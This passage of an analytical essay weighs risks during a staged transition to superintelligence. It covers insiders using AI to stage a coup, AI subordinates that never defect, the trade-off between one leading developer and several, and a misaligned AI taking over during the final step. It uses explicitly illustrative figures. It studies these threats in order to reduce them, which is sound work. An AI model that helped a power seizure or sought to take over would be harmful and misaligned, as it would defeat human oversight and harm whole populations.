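- A few insiders keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use them to gain power.

The danger from exclusive access could come first, because it doesn't require robot soldiers or any public deployment. A company whose automated researchers work in secret already has most of what it would need for a coup. An AI that reliably does what its developer wants will help a developer who wants a coup, so success at alignment doesn't remove the danger. The company could train the AI to refuse, but whoever controls the training could undo that.

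A sceptic can reply that armies and civil services will still consist mostly of people during a stage that lasts only a few years. That makes a takeover by replacement unlikely in a short stage. It does less to rule out the other two, because plotters have often needed only a few units on their side, provided everyone else believed resistance was hopeless. Superhuman planning and persuasion could help plotters create that belief.

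Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to forbid such uses, check models for hidden loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Legislators, courts and independent auditors could have access to systems as strong as the president's or the company's without anybody releasing the models or their weights to the public, so sharing may conflict less with preventing misuse than it seems to.

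### One leader or several

A developer that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken and can perhaps make others slow down too. But if it is reckless or wants power, nobody can stop it. Several developers of similar strength can check each other, but they have more reason to race.

Suppose a dominant leader could do enough safety work to reduce the risk of the last step to 15 per cent, while competitors in a race could reduce it only to 22 per cent. Suppose also that the chance of a permanent seizure of power is 5 per cent with one leader and 1 per cent with several. Total risk is then about 19 per cent with one leader and 23 per cent with several. The dominant leader is the safer choice unless its chance of seizing power permanently exceeds about 9 per cent. People who distrust governments and companies could easily put that chance higher.

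An agreement between a few developers, with inspections, could combine the slower pace with some of the checks. Carlsmith prefers a similar picture, in which many people could make everyone much safer through smaller contributions, none of them decisive. Some researchers hope instead that whoever gets a powerful AI first will use it for a "pivotal act", a single action that greatly improves everyone's safety. Carlsmith thinks his approach would also avoid giving anybody the power to impose such an act on the rest of the world.

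The best number of holders also depends on the ability. If each person with a dangerous tool has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster with it in a year, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is about 1 per cent with ten holders and 63 per cent with a thousand. Tools useful mainly for attack should therefore stay in few hands, while those useful mainly for defence become more useful as they spread. This benefit of spreading defensive tools is part of the case for what the programmer Vitalik Buterin calls "d/acc", speeding up defensive and decentralised technology ahead of the rest. The principle is hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws. One compromise is to give defenders access some weeks early, which helps only if they can install the fixes in that time.

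### Weighing harms that people can survive

Nobody has measured f and q for these dangers, but made-up values show how much the weighting matters:

| Event | Yearly rate (f) | Chance it is irreversible (q) | Contribution to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that cuts off essential services for weeks | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 1.5% | 1 in 100 | 0.015% |
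| War between major powers | 1% | 1 in 20 | 0.05% |
| Small group seizes a major country with AI | 0.5% | 1 in 5 | 0.1% |
| Total | 13% | | 0.175% |

A dictatorship run with AI subordinates is the rarest of these events, but it contributes more than half of h because it is the hardest to reverse. Ordinary dictatorships end when the dictator dies or subordinates change sides. AI subordinates might never change sides, and a regime that relied on them could outlast its founder. Epidemics and cyberattacks are far more likely but much easier to recover from. For example, Covid-19 killed millions of people but did not come close to ending civilisation.

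Counting every event as an irreversible catastrophe would make h 13 per cent. In the first worked example, the stage lasts three years and the risk of the last step falls from 30 to 15 per cent. Total risk with this h would be about 42 per cent even if entry were perfectly safe, so the stage would appear to increase risk. With the correct weights, total risk is about 15 per cent.

A survivable disaster can affect total risk by changing what people do next. Suppose a major cyberattack would make governments abandon an agreement on AI and so raise the risk of the last step from 15 to 20 per cent. If such attacks occur at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in three years is about 26 per cent, which adds about 1.3 percentage points to the risk of the last step. Cyberattacks directly contribute only 0.03 points over the same period. An attack could instead lower the risk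 of the last step by frightening governments into cooperating. Either way, the indirect effect belongs in s, and adding it to h as well would count it twice.

Harms that humanity would survive also matter in themselves. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be terrible even if it had no effect on humanity's long-term future, and a government might reasonably reject a stage that made such an epidemic likely. It should do so because of the deaths themselves, and should not count them as a fraction of an extinction.

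### When a stage lowers other risks

Since AI can also help to prevent pandemics and wars, h might be lower during the stage than it is today. A lower h would reduce the risk that the stage adds, but it can't by itself make the staged path safer than the direct route, because a successful superintelligence would end those dangers sooner there.

A lower background hazard during the stage can justify the risk of entering it if people would otherwise spend the same years waiting without the stage, for example during a halt. Suppose the background hazard is 0.5 per cent a year and the stage would cut it to 0.3 per cent for ten years. On these grounds alone, entering is worthwhile if the entry risk is less than about 2 per cent. If the background hazard is only 0.1 per cent a year, as in Binder's example, even removing it entirely for ten years would justify an entry risk of only about 1 per cent.

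A longer stage might also make society rich enough to protect itself. Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity can already build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In the model, faster growth raises the danger at first but shortens the perilous period. This argument assumes that the stage lasts decades and that society spends its new wealth on safety, so it applies better to a long-term stopping point than to a brief pause on the way to superintelligence.

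Protections that still work during the last step are more valuable. Secure computers, good disease surveillance and a public that is hard to manipulate would give a misaligned AI fewer ways to take over. Carlsmith doubts that such defences could contain a full superintelligence on their own, but they might stop slightly less capable systems or give people time to notice that something is wrong. Cutting the risk of the last step by a tenth, from 15 per cent to 13.5 per cent, would do as much good as removing a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year for fifteen years.
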